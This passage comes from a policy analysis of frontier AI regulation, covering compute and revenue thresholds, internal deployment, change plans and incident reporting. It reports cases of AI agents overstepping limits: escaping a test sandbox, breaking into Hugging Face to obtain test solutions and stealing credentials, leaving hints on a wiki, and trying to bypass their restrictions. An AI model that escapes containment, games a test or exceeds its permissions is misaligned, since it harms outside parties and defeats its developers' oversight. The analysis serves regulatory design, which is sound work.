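Small companies with capable models are a harder problem. A terrorist who wants help with a pathogen doesn't need this year's best model if last year's is good enough, and a small firm may be able to reproduce last year's model cheaply. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt warn in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that laws aimed at large developers may miss capable agents from smaller organisations. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that company-based rules might be inadequate in that case, though they think the largest developers would still need special oversight. For everyone else, they suggest spending heavily to make critical infrastructure harder to attack, and they admit they have no very good answer.

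A company threshold is the better way to decide who comes under continuing supervision, since no authority could keep inspectors inside hundreds of firms. It is a poor way to decide who must follow a rule about publishing weights, because the danger is the same whoever trained the model. A state could sensibly use a capability test for that rule and a company threshold for supervision.

### The thresholds in current law

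The EU AI Act uses training compute to help determine which models are covered. The European Commission generally considers a model general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives the figure for systemic risk as 10²⁵.

The three American state laws base a developer's duties on training compute and company size. A company that trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations is a "frontier developer" and must publish basic information about each new model and report critical safety incidents. If the company and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer" and must also publish a safety framework explaining how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. These definitions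 are the same in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archive copy of the California statute, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the state's RAISE Act, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The Illinois text is the version printed before the governor signed the act, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* dates to 6 July 2026.

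| Law | Training compute | Company size | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Above 10²³ for general-purpose models; above 10²⁵ for systemic risk | No revenue test | 2 August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Above 10²⁶ | Heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Above 10²⁶ | Same as California | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Above 10²⁶ | Same as California | 1 January 2027, but safety frameworks and audits from 2028 |

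A fixed compute threshold covers more models each year as computing gets cheaper. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* puts the number of models above 10²⁶ operations at a handful in 2026, but cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Most of those 200 will probably be well behind the frontier. The revenue test limits the burden in the American states because small developers have only the lighter duties. The EU has no such test, and its threshold for systemic risk is ten times lower, so it faces the problem of covering models behind the frontier sooner.

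The same thresholds can also miss capable models. Developers often use a large model's output to train a small one with similar abilities, a method called distillation. The RAISE Act as first signed covered distilled models with a compute cost above $5 million, according to JD Supra, but the amended text has no such rule. It can also be unclear which operations count toward a threshold. If a developer uses 6 × 10²⁵ operations to generate training examples with an existing model, then 5 × 10²⁵ to train a new model on them, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶. The new model is above the American threshold only if the first figure counts. California's definition expressly includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but doesn't mention generating training data.

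The EU can cover some models that its compute threshold misses, because the Commission can designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP as posing systemic risk if its capabilities are comparable to those of models above the threshold. In California, an earlier version of SB 53 let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer. According to the California State Assembly, legislators removed that power and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million to address opponents' objections.

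Revenue is easier to check than compute, but it does not reliably track danger. A laboratory could spend billions of investors' dollars on a powerful model, sell nothing, and never count as a large developer. A company that earned $100 million in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027 would not face the heavier duties until 2028, by which time it might have released several models. A high-revenue conglomerate with one mediocre model above the compute threshold has the same duties as a leading laboratory.

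New York's original test could have covered a laboratory with no sales, because it defined a large developer as one that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million on compute for such models. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment replaced this test with California's revenue test. The change made the two states' laws more consistent, but New York gave up what was arguably the better measure.

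The New York law does not cover companies that only build on other developers' models, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes. This exempts thousands of ordinary businesses. However, Gardhouse and colleagues argue that an agent's risks depend heavily on the tools and permissions it receives, and the company that grants them may not have trained the model.

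### Use inside the developer

A duty that begins when a product reaches the market does not cover the developer's own use of the product before then. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) define internal deployment as making a working system available only within the organisation that developed it. Employees might use such a system to write software, analyse customer data or design the next model.

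The internal version of a system can be riskier than the one customers receive. Developers often use "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, because refusals get in the way of research. They may also let a system change the company's code or start training runs, which no public chatbot can do. If an employee gives such a system a harmful instruction, or it behaves in an unintended way, it has more ways to cause damage. Rules that begin at release also miss incidents during testing, unless a separate reporting duty covers them.

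Kwon and Casper compared EU rules, the California and New York laws, and a federal bill (the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act) as they stood in January 2026. They found three gaps.

The scope of some laws is unclear when an AI system helps build its successor. These laws exempt research or define deployment as giving outsiders access, but such a system does research and useful work at the same time, so its developer can often describe it in whichever way avoids the duty.

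Assessments also tend to happen at fixed points, although internal systems can change all the time. A developer might assess a system in January, then fine-tune it every day in February and connect it to new tools. By March it could be much more capable, even if no single change looked important. Release dates can prompt new assessments of a public product, but an internal system may never be released.

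The remaining gap is that officials may not know an internal model exists, whereas customers, journalists and competitors can all examine a public one. A legal power to demand documents is of little use to an authority that doesn't know which company to ask or what to ask about.

The table shows how far each law reaches. It includes Illinois, whose law came after Kwon and Casper's comparison.

| Law or bill | Does it reach internal use? | Main weakness |
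|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Probably, if the developer uses the system in the EU | Detailed model reports are due when a model goes on the market |
| California SB 53 | Yes, for large developers | "Extensive" internal use has no definition; the state receives only summaries |
| New York RAISE Act | Yes, for large developers, which must also register | Same as California; registration identifies companies but not their internal systems |
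| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, for large developers, which must also register | Same as New York, though annual audits from 2028 may help |
| Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (bill) | Partly; officials could request code, data and weights | The ban on non-compliant deployment applies only when a system leaves the developer's custody |

The EU entry depends on two steps of legal interpretation. First, the Act covers a system that a company puts into service for its own use. Second, its preamble treats the underlying model as if the provider had placed it on the market. Kwon and Casper think most internal systems would fall under the Act this way, because internal use requires tools and connections that turn a model into a system. The exemption for systems built solely for scientific research should not cover commercial model development. Nobody has tested this reading in court,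 and a system that a developer uses only in California may fall outside the Act, because the Act refers to use in the EU.

The state laws are clearer. Large developers must explain in their frameworks how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its own oversight. They must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. California lets the developer choose that schedule, while New York and Illinois require the agency's agreement. However, developers don't have to publish a report on a new model until they make the model available to a third party.

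New York's registration duty begins earliest, because a large developer may not develop a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement covers the company's names, offices, main owners and contacts, so officials can use it to reach the company but not to decide what to ask.

Kwon and Casper suggest that duties could depend on what a system does, for example whether the company relies on its work, whether it can reach sensitive infrastructure, or whether it runs with reduced safeguards. Officials would have trouble checking these facts. A limit on the total compute a company uses to run an internal system would be easier to verify, but it would track the risk less closely. A compromise would be to define "extensive" use by permissions that companies already record. Duties could begin on the day a system first gets permission to change working code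 or start a training run. The SAFE AI Act's rule on testing before internal use would need a definition of this kind to work.

### When an update makes a new model

Once a law covers a model, someone must decide which changes trigger its duties again. California, New York and Illinois require a new public report for a "substantially modified" model, but leave large developers to explain in their frameworks how they decide which modifications are substantial. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to the AI Act's duties for model providers, is more specific. It calls for an updated report on a systemic-risk model when the model's capabilities change materially, and lists new tools and more computing power at the time of use as possible causes. The provider still judges whether the change is material.

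According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider under EU rules only if the modification uses more than one-third of the compute that trained the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 10²⁵. This protects businesses that make small adjustments, but compute is a poor guide to how much an adjustment matters. In a 2023 experiment, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than 20 cents, and the model then complied with many requests it had previously refused.

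Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid the question. They suggest that large developers report at regular intervals on major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in anything they are training, storing or using. Developers would also report big decisions made between regular reports, whether or not they called the result a new model. This is a good solution for disclosure, but it doesn't help an authority that has to approve a model before release, because approval has to apply to something definite.

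### Change plans for medical devices

Medical regulators have faced the same difficulty with software that improves through retraining. In the United States, the maker of a medical device normally needs new FDA permission for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. If every round of retraining required an application, makers might leave inferior software in use. In December 2022, Congress confirmed that the FDA could accept a predetermined change control plan, which the maker submits with the device. The agency published final guidance on these plans for AI devices two years later.

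A plan has three parts. The maker first describes the specific changes it expects to make. It then sets out a protocol for each change, covering the data, the retraining, the tests the new version must pass, and how the update will reach users. Finally, it assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, both separately and together. The FDA advises makers to keep the list of changes short enough that they can test everything on it.

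Suppose a company sells software that checks adults' chest X-rays for signs of a collapsed lung and moves images with those signs to the top of a radiologist's list. In its plan, the company might state that it will retrain the software on images from more hospitals and make it work with two more brands of scanner. The protocol might require a new version to detect at least 95 per cent of collapsed lungs in a fixed set of images, without more false alarms than before. If the new version passes, the company can install it without returning to the FDA, but the plan does not authorize the release of a version that fails.

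The company could not use this plan to start looking for tumours, examine children or send results to patients without a radiologist. Those changes would alter the device's purpose or the people it serves, so they would normally require a new application. Changing the plan itself would usually require one too, because the company could otherwise rewrite the tests after failing them.

### Could a general-purpose model have a change plan?

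The X-ray plan works because the software has one purpose and a doctor can check whether a lung has collapsed. A general-purpose model has many uses, and retraining it to write better software might also make it better at breaking into computers. A list of intended improvements would therefore leave out the changes that most concern a regulator.

Applications with a narrow purpose are better candidates, even if they run on a general-purpose model. The EU AI Act already has a similar rule for high-risk systems that continue to learn after sale. Changes the provider specified at the first conformity assessment do not count as substantial modifications. If the underlying model changes, though, the application's provider may not know enough about the change to tell whether its original plan still applies.

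For the general-purpose model itself, a plan could list limits instead of improvements. The developer and the regulator would agree on tests for dangerous abilities, with a maximum score for each. An update that stayed below those limits could go ahead without a new review. New tools, greater autonomy inside the company and publication of the weights would fall outside the plan, whatever the test scores. The American state laws already require large developers to write down how they recognise a substantial modification, but no official has to approve those criteria. Requiring approval would make the criteria more like an FDA plan.

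The plan would also have to specify which earlier version the developer compares each update with.

**Illustration 3.** Suppose a model scores 40 out of 100 on a test of cyberattack skill when officials review it. The plan requires a new review if an update raises the score by 5 points or more. Every month, the developer releases an update that adds 3 points.

If the developer compares each update with the one before, the increase never reaches 5 points, and after twelve months the model scores 76 without another review. If the developer compares each update with the last version that officials reviewed, the second update scores 46 and requires a new review. At the same pace, officials would review every second update, or six a year.

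The second rule is safer, but six reviews a year for each major model would be a lot of work for a small authority, and the scores would be only as reliable as the tests. A change plan for a general-purpose model would therefore be useful mainly for sorting routine updates from those that need attention, and the regulator would need the power to suspend the plan if experience after release contradicted the test results.

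## Setting the duty to report incidents

A regulator can suspend a change plan only if it learns that a model has misbehaved. It usually has to learn this from the developer, so the law must specify which events developers report, how soon and to whom. Such rules are recent. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) listed only China and the European Union as having mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI in July 2025. California and New York followed later that year. Several incidents in 2026 showed that the exact wording of these rules matters a great deal.

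### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had switched off some safety filters and put the agents in a sandbox, a computing environment whose only internet access was through a program for installing software packages. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026), a law firm's account based on statements from OpenAI and Hugging Face, reports that the agents used a previously unknown flaw in that program to get out, then moved through OpenAI's research systems until they reached a machine with internet access. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets, because they had inferred that it probably held the solutions to the test. Over a weekend they collected passwords and access keys and spread through several of its internal systems.

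Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. Five days later, OpenAI said that its own agents had carried it out and that it had learned of the problem only after Hugging Face's announcement.

### Which events count

The EU AI Act defines a serious incident by its results. As DLA Piper (2025) sets out, an incident or malfunction of an AI system is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to one of these:

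- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Companies have complained that many of these terms are vague. A more basic limitation is that the list covers only harms. If an agent escapes from its sandbox and operates on the internet for a week without damaging anything, its developer may have no serious incident to report, even though the escape is alarming.

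In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, an October article for Lawfare, Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch (2026) argue that the Hugging Face breach was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. If agents broke into the same servers and left without taking or changing anything, the regulator would want to know about the escape just as much, but a lawyer would struggle to find the harm that the definition requires.

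HSF Kramer was more cautious about the July breach, because whether it met the definition depended on consequences that investigators had not yet established.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) partly closes this gap by having signatories report serious cybersecurity breaches, including cases in which a model copies its own weights out of secure storage. But the Code also adopts the Act's definitions, and the Act's list of four harms doesn't mention cybersecurity, so a signatory could argue that a breach is reportable only if it leads to one of those harms.

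The Act also may not have covered the Hugging Face breach. It exempts research, testing and development of models that have not been placed on the market, and MLex (2026) reported that lawmakers and legal experts were debating how this exemption applies to a model that escapes from a test. According to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, OpenAI said that the model mainly responsible was an internal research model it had never released. On a narrow reading of the Act, OpenAI did not have to report that model's actions.

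One argument for the opposing reading is that the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. A test that reaches another company's servers has arguably become a real-world test, even if nobody intended it. Signatories of the Code have also committed to report serious incidents across a model's whole lifecycle. OpenAI named GPT-5.6 Sol as the second model involved. If that model was already on the EU market, the exemption would not cover its part in the attack.

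The second reading fits the purpose of a reporting rule better, but a company could adopt the first in good faith. Legislators could resolve the ambiguity by stating that the exemption ends when a model affects systems outside the test. The ambiguity is a small part of the wider gap around internal use.

American state law would probably have missed the breach too. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain that California, New York and Illinois all use the same definition of a "critical safety incident". It has four categories, and three of them require actual harm, starting at bodily injury. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer, and Arnold and Llerena divide it into three conditions:

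1. The model must use deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring. OpenAI's agents did bypass restrictions, but they may simply have used every available means to finish the task, and nothing published by July showed whether they had tried to hide it.
2. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour. The July test aimed to measure hacking skill in a closed environment, so an attack on a real company arguably qualifies.
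3. The incident must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. With no injuries and limited financial damage, this is the hardest condition to meet.

All three conditions must hold at once. Arnold and Llerena point out that without the details a report is supposed to supply, nobody can tell whether a model was deceptive or has become more dangerous. They would require reports of events likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risk, such as an unexpected ability in biology or hacking, or the failure of a safeguard. Deception alone would be enough to require a report, but it would no longer be necessary.

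Their test would catch more of the right events, but it is less definite, because a developer can check whether somebody has died more easily than whether officials would find an event surprising. That is one reason they want an agency to have the power to refine the list by regulation.

Definitions based on a single failure can also miss harm that several systems cause together. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticises the Commission's draft guidance on high-risk systems for assuming that an incident involves one system and one event. It cites pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market that reacted to each other until prices rose, although no company had told its algorithm to collude. In such a case, every provider could truthfully say that its own system had worked as designed.

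### Two incidents without obvious harm

Two other cases from 2026 are closer to the minimum threshold in the EU definition. Between 11 May and 2 July, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used DseWiki, a German site for software developers, to store results and leave links, answers and hints for later agents. Four security researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, according to the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color. Some agents also tried to get around their own restrictions or exploit security flaws in the site.

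OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September and called it a case of misalignment. Two days later a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said the Commission had received an incident report from the company. He would not say when it arrived, so outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI reported "without undue delay", as the Act requires. TNW noted that nobody had shown any measurable harm. In *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, a training company's blog post, Hennis (2026) couldn't place the episode under any of the four harms.

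News reports disagree about what OpenAI filed. TNW and ABC Color both understood Regnier to be talking about DseWiki. But Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on 18 September, stated that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face breach and not the wiki incident. In the remarks ABC Color quoted, Regnier doesn't name the incident OpenAI reported, which may explain the confusion.

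The other case concerns RubyGems, an online registry of software packages. Independent researchers said in September that OpenAI agents had targeted it in May and looked for ways to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the claim about the flaw. The Commission told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not filed a formal report. Euractiv inferred that OpenAI might be interpreting "serious incident" fairly narrowly.

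That may be the correct reading of the Act. If so, the AI Office depended on outside researchers and OpenAI's goodwill to hear about agents misbehaving on someone else's website. Under a well-designed reporting rule, the Commission would already have known how many incidents there had been. Instead, by late November it was asking both OpenAI and Anthropic for the number (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

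### The current rules side by side

The table gives the position in December 2026.

| Rule | Clock starts | Time limit for first report | Who receives it | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | When the provider or, where applicable, the company using the system learns of the incident | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement; 10 days for a death; 15 days for other serious incidents | National authority, or the AI Office for systems it supervises | Not in practice; high-risk rules start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
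| AI Act, Article 55 (models with systemic risk) | Not specified | "Without undue delay" | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | Yes, since August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 |
| Code of Practice (same models) | When the signatory learns that its model was involved | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | Same as Article 55 | Yes, for companies that signed |
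| California SB 53 | When the developer discovers the incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | Yes, since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | When the developer determines that an incident occurred | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | From 1 January 2027 |

The first row follows the European Commission's *Article 73*, the official text as amended in July 2026. The article is already law, but its reporting duty probably covers nothing until the postponed high-risk rules apply. The Commission was also late with guidance on how to comply, which the Act required by 2 August 2025. Its *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) dates from the end of September and offered only a draft for comment.

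In California, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must also tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. New York's starting point comes from the announcement Governor Kathy Hochul made when she signed the original act in December 2025.

Short time limits get warnings to people while they can still act on them, but they also take engineers away from containing the incident and produce reports full of guesses. The EU rules handle this by letting a company send an incomplete report first and the rest later. Arnold and Llerena similarly suggest that the company send a bare notice at once and a full account after it has dealt with the problem. Even a two-day limit is then not very demanding, because the first message can be a paragraph long.

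### When the clock starts

Every deadline in the table that has a defined start runs from when somebody at the company knows something about the incident. This made little difference for the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI learned of its agents' involvement no earlier than 16 July, so the Code's five-day limit could not have expired before 21 July, the day OpenAI went public. Financial Express' *Europe's stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2* reports that, according to Commission officials, OpenAI had told them before then. On those facts OpenAI met the deadline, but only because Hugging Face had noticed the attack within days.

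Reporting is delayed when nobody notices an incident, as happened with an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The unauthorised access took place in June 2026 and was discovered in August, and the Australian government heard about it on 10 September.

**Illustration 4.** For simplicity, this illustration takes 15 June as the date of the access and 15 August as the date the developer discovered it. The table applies the time limits above to those dates, whether or not each rule would have covered the event.

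| Time limit after discovery | Report due | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 17 August | 63 |
| 72 hours | 18 August | 64 |
| 5 days | 20 August | 66 |
| 15 days | 30 August | 76 |
| What happened | 10 September | 87 |

It took 61 days to discover the access and another 26 to notify the government. Any of these time limits would have shortened the second period but not the first. Shortening a 15-day limit to 2 days, which companies would strongly resist, would save 13 days, while discovering the access within a week would have saved 54.

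The result doesn't depend much on the assumed dates. Even if the access happened on June 30 and the discovery on August 1, a month passed before any reporting period could start.

Setting the reporting deadline from when a company becomes aware of an incident also gives companies a reason not to look for incidents, because the deadline never starts for those they don't find. The Code's wording makes this slightly worse, since its deadline runs only from when the signatory knows that its own model was involved. A company could know for weeks that someone had attacked a website from its network, and the deadline would not start until it traced the attack to an agent.

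American health privacy law partly addresses this problem by treating a hospital that loses patients' records as having discovered the breach on the first day it would have known by exercising reasonable diligence. An AI law could use the same test, and could also treat a credible warning from an outsider as awareness. Lawyers would argue about what diligence required, but developers would have a reason to look for incidents. The law could also require every report to state when the event began, when the company found it and how. An authority that repeatedly saw two-month gaps between an event's start and its discovery could work on improving detection, which no reporting deadline can do.

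### Who must report

Reporting duties can fall on the developer, on the company that uses the system, or on the victim. HSF Kramer explains that a victim's duties don't change because the attacker was an AI agent. Under EU data protection law, an organisation that becomes aware of a personal data breach must normally notify the authority within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. Important service providers covered by NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, must send an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within a month. One attack can therefore require several companies to report to different authorities by different deadlines.

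This duplication has some value, because an official would have needed both Hugging Face's account of the damage and OpenAI's account of the agents to understand what had happened. But companies should not have to write up the same facts repeatedly. Article 73 limits the repetition for some high-risk systems, such as medical devices, whose providers already report under equivalent EU rules. Those providers file an AI report only for infringements of fundamental-rights obligations, which the other rules are less likely to cover.

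Outsiders also need a way to report incidents. Researchers, not OpenAI or any authority, discovered what the agents were doing on DseWiki. Signatories of the Code must tell users and companies that build on their models how to report incidents, and California must run a system for the public to report them. Neither arrangement gives much help to the owner of an obscure website who sees strange edits and doesn't know which company's agents made them.

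### What a report contains and who reads it

Under the Code, a company's first report covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, the evidence of the model's role, the company's response so far, and its recommendations to the authorities. The company then sends an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The final report includes a root cause analysis, with the inputs and outputs that led to the harm and any safeguards that failed. The Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*.

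California requires much less. A developer reports the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use. Arnold and Llerena doubt that this would tell officials what they need to know. For the Hugging Face breach, they would want to know how hard the sandbox was to escape, what instructions and incentives OpenAI had given the agents, whether it had seen similar behaviour before, and how long it took to find and stop the attack. A two-sentence summary could describe either an escape from a badly configured sandbox, which calls for better engineering at one company, or an escape from a well-built one, which affects every developer.

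Article 73 has a useful rule that a provider must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later investigation into the causes. A developer's natural reaction to a misbehaving model is to retrain or replace it at once. That may be right, but the developer should first save a copy of the model and its logs.

Reports also have to reach somebody who can act on them. Arnold and Llerena criticise provisions in some state laws that restrict the sharing of companies' internal-use assessments, because a state emergency office can do little about a national security threat. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) suggests that existing regulators could address some of the problems that reports reveal, without new AI-specific powers. A bank regulator, for instance, could act on a report that an AI agent had made unauthorised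 payments, but only if someone forwarded it.

Full publication would bring in more expertise. Much of the useful analysis of the Hugging Face breach came from people outside government who read the companies' statements. But a report may describe a security flaw that nobody has fixed, and a company that expects its report to be made public will have a lawyer write it cautiously. California compromises by exempting individual reports from its public records law and publishing an anonymised annual summary. There are so few developers, though, that readers may be able to guess which company an anonymous report came from.

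### How much goes unreported

The longest experience with mandatory reporting of this kind is with medical devices, and it isn't encouraging. In 1986 the US General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that fewer than 1 per cent of device problems in hospitals were reported to the FDA. The more serious a problem was, the less likely the FDA was to hear about it. Manufacturers had been legally required to report for less than two years, and hospitals were not yet required to, so the figure reflects a system that relied on hospitals to volunteer information more than it reflects mandatory reporting today.

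Later evidence shows that requiring companies to report incidents helps but doesn't solve the problem. Medical device makers must now report a death, a serious injury or a dangerous malfunction within 30 days of learning of it. In a 2025 study in the *BMJ*, Alexander Everhart and colleagues examined more than four million manufacturer reports sent to the FDA between 2019 and 2022. Roughly 70 per cent arrived on time, nearly a tenth took more than six months, and many of the rest had missing or invalid dates. The study could not count the events that manufacturers never reported.

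Incidents are easier to discover in frontier AI than in medicine in some ways, and harder in others. An AI agent usually leaves a detailed log, whereas a nurse who has trouble with an infusion pump may just fetch another one without recording the problem. But a patient's family often knows that something went wrong, while an incident at an AI developer may have no witnesses except employees.

Under-reporting also makes incident counts hard to interpret. If one developer files thirty reports in a year and another files two, the first may have worse models, better monitoring or a more cautious legal department. If the authority held the thirty reports against the first developer, developers would soon report fewer incidents.

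### Protection for those who report

Aviation has gone furthest in separating reports from punishment. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had descended too early after misunderstanding an air traffic clearance. Six weeks before, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never heard about the incident.

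The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975 and handed it to NASA the following year, because pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the authority that could suspend their licences. NASA removes identifying details before it shares a report. The FAA does not use the reports to punish people, and it waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days and meets certain other conditions. These protections do not cover accidents or crimes. The programme now receives around 100,000 reports a year.

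Evidence from Denmark suggests that legal protection can greatly increase incident reporting. In 2001 the country made reporting compulsory for aviation staff, kept the reports confidential and protected those who filed them from penalties. Peter Nørbjerg of Naviair, the Danish air traffic control company, wrote that reports from controllers rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. Since Denmark changed several things at once, nobody can say how much of the increase came from the protection. The increase also doesn't prove that flying became safer, although controllers had clearly been leaving many incidents unreported.

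The comparison between aviation and AI works best for individual employees. An engineer who misconfigured a sandbox is in much the same position as a pilot who misread a clearance, and could report to a body that has no power to punish. But developers are companies that make commercial decisions about how much to spend on safety, and a rule that forgave any failure they reported would let them escape penalties simply by filing a report.

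EU practice gives companies more limited protection. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that, according to the Commission, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. The Commission may still investigate what the report describes. This seems reasonable if the authority also punishes failure to report more severely than the incident itself. Otherwise, a company that expects a fine either way will do better to keep quiet and hope nobody finds out.

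Some people worry that mandatory rules will drive out voluntary disclosure. Laseter, quoted in UVA Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026), warns that badly designed regulation could leave both government and industry knowing less about new kinds of failure. His concern has some basis, because companies facing a strict legal definition tend to report only what it requires. But companies that disclose voluntarily attract more scrutiny than less cooperative competitors, as Arnold and Llerena observe, and a general duty to report reduces that disadvantage.

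### Near misses

The Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. Hennis points out that the AI Act doesn't use the term. Signatories of the Code use near misses to identify risks and to decide when to revise their safety plans and model reports. When they report a serious incident, they also include any related pattern of near misses. The AI Office may therefore learn about near misses only after a serious incident has happened.

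The main argument for sending reports earlier, which the TWA crash illustrates, is that near misses are more common than disasters and often have the same causes. The activity on DseWiki and RubyGems began in May, two months before the Hugging Face breach. If the AI Office had known in June that OpenAI's agents were acting on outside websites in ways nobody intended, it could have asked how the company contained agents during tests. But OpenAI would have had to notice the activity at the time, and there is no public evidence that it did.

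The case against requiring a report each time an AI agent runs into its restrictions is that the reports would be burdensome and mostly uninformative. During training and testing, this may happen thousands of times a day, and it nearly always means only that the restrictions work.

**Illustration 5.** Suppose that 20 near misses a year deserve an official's attention. Staff spend half an hour on each report and flag some for a closer look, which takes 20 hours per flagged report. They flag 90 per cent of the reports that deserve attention and, by mistake, 5 per cent of the others. One employee works 1,650 hours a year.

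| Reports a year | Flagged | Share of flagged reports that are important | Staff needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 117 | 15 per cent | 2 |
| 50,000 | 2,517 | 0.7 per cent | 46 |

Two people could handle the smaller number of reports. With 50,000 reports, 46 people would spend most of their time on false alarms and probably start to miss the important reports.

A near-miss rule needs a narrow definition. It could cover unplanned events in which a model got past at least one safeguard, or in which only luck or a last-minute intervention prevented harm. Developers would then have to report an agent that left its sandbox, whatever it did next, but not one that tried to get past an access restriction and gave up. The most serious near misses, such as an escape onto the internet, should have the same reporting deadline as an actual cyberattack, because another developer may be running the same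 software.

A periodic report would be enough for the rest. Arnold and Llerena favour periodic reporting for many events that don't need an urgent response, and would let companies combine and anonymise some of their reports. A quarterly count of near misses by type, with a paragraph on any new type, would be little extra work for a developer that already tracks them under the Code. A specialist who sees only counts can miss an unusual case, so the authority should be able to ask for the full record behind any number.

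## Monitoring systems in use

Post-market monitoring collects data whether or not anyone complains, whereas an incident report exists only if somebody notices a problem and decides to report it. Suppose that several employers use the same software to rank job applicants, and that after an update it starts scoring people with career gaps lower. Rejected applicants receive an email that doesn't mention the score, and each recruiter sees a plausible list of candidates. Nobody has a reason to report anything, but a provider that compares scores from before and after the update can find the change within days.

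### What a count of reports leaves out

Drug regulators know the weaknesses of voluntary reports well. *Developing a Standardized and Reusable Method to Link Distributed Health Plan Databases*, a research protocol, lists those of the FDA's database of side-effect reports: under-reporting, uneven quality, and a frequent lack of the details needed to tell whether the drug was responsible. The database also doesn't show how many people took the drug. Twenty reports of liver damage are alarming if a thousand people took it, but much less so if ten million did.

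The amount of use, which is needed to turn a count of reports into a rate, should be easier to find for AI. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that four large vendors already record how many tokens (the fragments of text that models process) go in and out with each request, because they bill customers for them. It concluded that a regulator who required such records could expect companies to comply fairly soon. The records would show whether reports had doubled because a model got worse or because twice as many people were using it, but they wouldn't reveal any harm.

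Under-reporting also makes it harder to notice when a model gets worse.

**Illustration 6.** Suppose that a model causes an average of 10 harmful events a month and that the regulator receives a report of each one. If the events are independent, the number of reports in a month follows a Poisson distribution, in which the chance of exactly k reports is e^(−λ) × λᵏ / k!, where λ is the monthly average. An alarm set at 17 or more reports would go off by chance in about 3 per cent of months while the average is still 10. If the average doubles to 20, the alarm would go off in about 78 per cent of months.

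If people report only a tenth of the events, the doubling raises the average from 1 report a month to 2. An alarm set at 4 or more reports has a similar rate of false alarms but catches the doubling in only about 14 per cent of months. The table also includes a case in which people report about half the events.

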